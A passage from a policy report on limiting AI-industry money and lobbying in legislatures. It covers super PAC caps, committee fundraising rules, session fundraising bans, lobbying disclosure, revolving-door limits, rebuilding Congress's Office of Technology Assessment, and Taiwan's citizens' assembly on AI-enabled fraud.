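| Disclosure of original donors | Stops nothing; main donors already public | Stops nothing; reveals who gave the $24.3 million |
| Constitutional amendment | Would let Congress cap every gift and all spending | Same |

The cap on gifts to super PACs is the only reform short of a constitutional amendment that would stop most of Leading the Future's money. A rule that binds only corporations would not cover the two founders' $50 million or whatever the Brockmans gave, and the firm's partners could replace its gifts with their own.

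Corporate bans could restrict the safety camp more, because Public First's super PACs depend on transfers from a nonprofit. The nonprofit's donors could get around the ban by giving to the super PACs directly, but they would lose their anonymity, and some might choose not to give.

The bans would matter more for Meta, which has used company money in state races, although Mark Zuckerberg could pay for Meta's campaigns himself. They would also have stopped much of the money behind the crypto network Fairshake. A ban that covered only state races could still affect frontier AI laws.

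## Rules inside the legislature: lobbying, fundraising and technical advice

Courts have blocked most limits on outside spending, but legislators can still limit whom they raise money from and which lobbyists they meet, and choose where they get technical advice. Congress could make many of these changes without a statute, because the Constitution lets each chamber write its own rules.

### Money from interests before a committee

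Companies give partly because of what a member's committee can do for them. In *Money in Exile* (2016), Eleanor Neff Powell and Justin Grimmer studied House members who lost committee seats because their party lost an election and had fewer places to fill. These members had not chosen to leave, which avoids much of the selection problem. Business PACs then gave them less. Donors evidently cared about the seat as well as the person in it, though the study does not show that their gifts changed any bill.

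A rule against legislators taking money from interests with business before their own committees would remove this incentive. RepresentUs, a campaign group, includes such a rule in its model law for Congress. The rule could have stopped Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, from accepting the maximum donation from Sam Altman.

California's Levine Act sets a similar rule for permits and contracts. It bars many state and local officials from taking more than $500 from anyone whose application they are deciding, but it exempts the legislature. A committee rule would have to define an industry, because a bill can affect thousands of companies, while a permit has a named applicant. A definition limited to frontier developers would miss Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in them, and one that covered every company with a stake in AI would include much of the economy.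 Donors could also give instead to party committees, which since June 2026 have been able to pay for a candidate's campaign without limit.

*The Clean House Compact*, by the political scientists Adam Bonica and Jake Grumbach (2026), proposes that House Democrats adopt four commitments through House and caucus rules. It avoids the problem of definition by covering all corporate PACs. Members would take no corporate PAC money and stop appearing as featured guests at super PAC events; give up trading individual stocks; refuse lobbying contacts from recent colleagues; and clean up the party's own fundraising. Those who did not comply would lose access to top committees, chairmanships and money from the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), the party's House campaign arm.

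Bonica and Grumbach prefer rules to pledges because a member who gives up money while others keep taking it bears the cost but does little for the party's reputation. Fundraising also helps members gain power inside the party. The DCCC sets each member's dues according to the value of their committee seat. Members on powerful committees get more offers from companies, and their higher dues give them more reason to accept. If members gave up PAC money but their dues stayed the same, they would have to replace that money, and AI executives could still give $7,000 each from their own pockets.

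The compact would therefore do little to reduce AI money in particular. Corporate PACs can give each candidate only small sums, and many members of the new Congress already refuse their money. Leading the Future can advertise for a candidate who never attends its events. Rules that the Democratic caucus enforced through party benefits would not bind Republicans, and no House rule binds senators.

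Democrats have a reason to adopt at least some of the compact. In exit polls, 90% of voters called corruption a major or crucial factor in their vote, but only 37% thought Democrats would handle it better than Republicans. The New Democrat Coalition has endorsed a ban on stock trading, but its agenda does not mention corporate PACs, super PAC events or lobbying by former members.

### Fundraising during a session

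Among states whose legislatures met in 2024, MultiState counted 25 that ban some political donations during the legislative session. *Contributor Beware* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, explains that the bans differ in whether they apply to every donor or only to lobbyists, and in whether they cover donations to challengers as well as incumbents.

These differences determine what an AI company could still do. Kansas bars contributions from lobbyists, political committees and companies but exempts individuals who are not lobbyists, according to the Kansas Legislature's *Contributions; limitations during legislative session; solicitation of contributions* (2023). An AI executive who is not a lobbyist could therefore donate personally on the day of a vote. Minnesota's ban covers political committees and lobbyists during regular sessions only, according to the Minnesota Revisor of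 Statutes' *Contributions and Solicitations During Legislative Session* (2024). In 2023 the state also barred these committees and lobbyists from buying tickets to candidates' events during the session.

Maine goes further. Its ban covers lobbyists' clients and employers as well as lobbyists, applies to the governor, and extends to gifts made through a legislator's political committee (State of Maine, *Contributions & Gifts to Officials*). Washington State bars officials from soliciting or accepting contributions from anyone, starting 30 days before a regular session (Washington State Legislature, *Time limit for state official to solicit or accept contributions*).

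A ban on contributions during the legislative session keeps a gift from arriving close to a vote. Donors seem to care about that timing. Thomas Stratmann found in *The Market for Congressional Votes* (1998) that farm groups' gifts to House members clustered around votes on farm bills. But there is little evidence on whether these bans change legislation, and a large effect would be surprising because a donor can usually give the same amount a few months earlier.

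Texas has one of the strictest bans on gifts to officeholders during legislative sessions. It starts 30 days before a regular session and lasts until 20 days after the session ends, when the governor's time to veto bills runs out. For the session in which legislators plan to take up data centres, the ban will start in mid-December 2026. But the Meta-backed PAC spent its $1.2 million on the primaries in March, nine months earlier. The ban also does not stop independent spending.

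A ban that ended with the session would also have missed the most important changes to New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul negotiated six months after legislators passed it. Congress, by contrast, meets for most of the year, so a similar ban there would leave House members, who run every two years, little time to raise money, while a challenger who was not covered could raise it all year.

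### Publishing contacts and bill text

Federal lobbying reports list the chamber or agency that a company contacted but not the member or aide. Since 2015, lobbyists in Ireland have had to file reports three times a year naming the officials they contacted, the subject and the result they wanted. Opponents of a proposal can then see whom to approach, but an official may already have decided by the time a report appears.

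The European Union puts more of the duty to disclose lobbying on officials. Senior European Commission officials have published their meetings with lobbyists since 2014, and all members of the European Parliament have had to do so since 2023. The member who leads work on a bill must also list the people and groups that gave input. Corporate Europe Observatory needed the meeting records to show that industry dominated the Commission's meetings on AI in 2023, but publishing them did not correct the imbalance. The rules also do not bind national governments, through which Mistral came closest to removing the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models.

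Neither system would necessarily have revealed Anthropic's draft frontier bill. A chamber could require members to publish any draft that an outside group gives them and name its author. Publication might lead groups to revise their drafts, as criticism of Anthropic's leaked draft led the company to promise a rewrite of the preemption clause.

Researchers can sometimes trace such text without a disclosure rule. In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare state bills with model bills written by interest groups. They found more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from models over eight years, and more than 2,100 of them became law. But the software needs the original text, which lobbyists for AI companies usually hand over in private. A company could also describe the clause it wants over the phone, or ask a trade association to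 send it. Disclosure would expose whole drafts more effectively than a one-sentence change to a threshold.

### Waiting periods

Former senators may not lobby Congress for two years after leaving office, and former House members may not for one year. Senior House aides may not lobby their old office or committee for a year. Congress tightened these rules in 2007, and Bruce Cain and Lee Drutman found in *Congressional Staff and the Revolving Door* (2014) that aides covered by the new rules became less likely to register as lobbyists. Some may have done similar work without registering, such as planning campaigns while others contacted lawmakers, because federal law exempts people who spend less than 20% of their time for a client on lobbying.

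The case for waiting periods rests on evidence that companies pay for personal connections. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists still knew as much about policy, so clients must have been paying partly for access to the senator.

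The compact would lengthen the wait to five years and require sitting members and their offices to refuse lobbying contacts from former members and senior staff. House Democrats would therefore not have to pass a law restricting people who had already left. The ban would also cover lobbying by sitting members' immediate families.

AI companies could adapt easily. A company with many lobbyists could send one who had never worked in the House. Companies could also hire from the White House, as they did in 2025 and 2026, because the compact covers only people leaving Congress. A longer wait would still reduce the value of hiring a committee aide right after the aide helped write an AI bill.

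### Why Congress lost its technology office

A company's advice matters less when legislators can get good advice elsewhere. From 1972 the Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress reports on the likely effects of new technologies, about 750 documents in total. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office. The reports set out options without recommending one. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995.

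Explanations for the closure differ. Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) blames Newt Gingrich, the Republican House Speaker at the time. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes a wider effort to shrink government and complaints that the office was slow, was sometimes biased and duplicated other agencies' work. Erica Goldman argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that the office closed because too few members of Congress ever used it.

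Goldman's explanation fits how the office worked. Only committee chairs, the board and the office's director could start an assessment, so most members had no direct way to ask for one. If Goldman is right, a new office that writes excellent long reports for a few committees could close for the same reason.

The old Office of Technology Assessment showed that a technical agency can earn the trust of both parties. By the end of 1977, its first director had left, its board's Republican vice chair had quit, and board members had their own aides working inside the office. The board then stepped back from hiring and from choosing expert panels. In 1984 the Pentagon asked the office to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and it refused. An office advising on frontier AI would need the same independence when a developer disliked its findings.

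### What the other agencies supply

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has written technology assessments since 2002. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists three on generative AI, covering its development, its commercial use and its effects on people and the environment. None of the listed titles concerns testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. GAO also answered more than 640 requests for direct help from members of Congress in fiscal 2025, providing briefings, data and comments on bills, but 218 of those requests concerned the law on government spending.

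Even with the 5.9% budget increase it requested, GAO would have 10.2% fewer staff in fiscal 2027 than at the end of fiscal 2024. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* warned that a proposed cut could eliminate 2,200 jobs and end GAO's technology assessments. Congress instead kept GAO's direct funding flat for fiscal 2026.

The Congressional Research Service, which answers questions from members and their staff, has about 596 employees and handles some 75,000 requests a year on every subject, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings. The service asked for $1.6 million in 2026 for staff with AI skills and a specialised model, about as much as Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first quarter.

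Committees have also lost staff. They employ 33% fewer people than in 1994, and the support agencies employ 39% fewer, according to *Republicans’ cognitive dissonance about Congress* from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

AI might help fill the gap, but its first results in Congress have been poor. When the research service tested it on bill summaries, less than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). The House office that turns members' ideas into legal text has also had trouble with AI-written bills full of errors, according to *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (Moon, 2026). AI makes bills easier to produce, which leaves more work for the people who check whether they would do what their sponsors want.

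### Rebuilding technical advice

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so it could restart the office by funding it. The House voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final budget didn't include the money. Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) asked for the same amount for fiscal 2026. That is less than a fifth of the office's 1995 budget, after inflation, and about what Meta spends on federal lobbying in one quarter.

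Under the old law, the office's board can subpoena documents and witnesses by majority vote, so it could obtain test results that a developer does not want to share. But the law forbids the office to run laboratories or test facilities, so it would have to rely on others, such as the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test models.

In late October 2026 Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment as a Congressional Office of Technology. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, reports that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, which addresses the old complaint that its predecessor was slow. The bill's sponsors include Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer, who disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws. The bill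 sets no budget, and like the AI bills it will lapse in early January.

Under the proposal, scientists and engineers could work for the office for up to a year while on leave from universities, research groups or industry. An engineer from OpenAI could therefore advise Congress on a safety test and then return to the company that had to pass it. The office could bar such staff from questions that affect their employers, but a strict rule would exclude much of the expertise it needs. This weakness matters more for AI than for most subjects because frontier developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models best.

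Outside groups already lend technical staff to Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) praises TechCongress, which places technologists in members' offices, and quotes Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, saying "we need to dramatically increase the base knowledge of Congress". In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices through another organisation. The fellows may give honest advice, but whoever pays for them can choose which specialists Congress hears from. Public funding for technical staff would remove that advantage from both the AI industry and AI safety funders.

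### Whether advice changes decisions

Adam Zelizer tested the effect of expert advice in a state legislature by randomly choosing which members received briefings on particular bills. *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019) reports that the briefings made members more likely to support the bills, and that colleagues who shared an office influenced one another. A briefing can therefore also influence members who did not receive it. The bills did not pit a rich industry against its critics, though, and members might be harder to persuade if lobbyists were also briefing them.

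A larger experiment in Brazil measured changes in policy. Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini, in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), randomly invited mayors to a session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. The invitation raised the share of towns that adopted such letters by 10 percentage points. Reminder letters are cheap and raise money, so almost no one had a reason to oppose them. The experiment shows that some officials fail to act only because they lack information. That may be true of details in AI bills, such as reporting deadlines, but it is less likely to explain a fight over liability.

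Legislators with less help also seem to rely more on business. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that state legislators with fewer resources were more likely to use model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group with corporate members. Legislators who already agree with the council may also prefer small staffs, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. The finding fits Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as free labour and suggests that public staff could replace some of that labour.

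### Taiwan's citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly gives legislators advice from ordinary people, who are chosen at random, question experts and then say what they would do. In March 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs texted 200,000 random phone numbers, inviting people to discuss AI and false information online. It chose about 450 volunteers to reflect the population. They met by video for a day in groups of about ten, with software to manage the discussion, and answered a survey.

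Participants strongly supported making online platforms verify the identity of their advertisers. Scammers at the time were using AI to fake celebrity endorsements. In July 2024 Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large advertising platforms to do this. Platforms that fail to act on fraudulent advertisements can share liability for victims' losses.

The assembly probably helped by giving officials evidence that informed citizens wanted duties that large platforms might resist. But the law might have passed without it, because the public was already angry about scams and the ministry that ran the assembly also worked on the policy. The assembly's close connection to officials may also explain why its result was not ignored.

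Random selection of an assembly's members makes it hard for a company to fill the room with its allies, as it can at a public hearing. A company could still influence the outcome through the experts and briefing papers, so organisers need advisers from both sides. An assembly on frontier AI could decide whether developers should pay for the harm their models cause, or whether the government should be able to stop a release. Legislators and their staff would still have to turn the assembly's decision into law, and lobbyists could persuade them to change it at that stage.

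### Who loses access

Expert staff can leave for industry too. A technologist who learns how Congress writes AI rules becomes more valuable to the companies that must follow them, and those companies can pay far more than a committee does. A five-year bar on contacts would reduce that value, but it could also discourage good candidates from taking the job. Higher pay would help, as would a rule that let former staff do research and engineering for a developer but not lobby their old colleagues.

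Strict limits on contact could also deprive legislators of facts that only companies have. If California's legislators had refused to read Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, they would have lost its engineering advice along with its lobbying. Publishing such letters is better than refusing them, because other experts can then check the advice. Legislatures would need an exception for details that could help attackers, such as an unfixed weakness in a model, and companies would try to broaden it.

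Limits on contact would also affect groups that lobby for safety rules. A small organisation may depend on one former committee aide who knows how to get an amendment into a bill, and a five-year bar could end its only access to the legislature.
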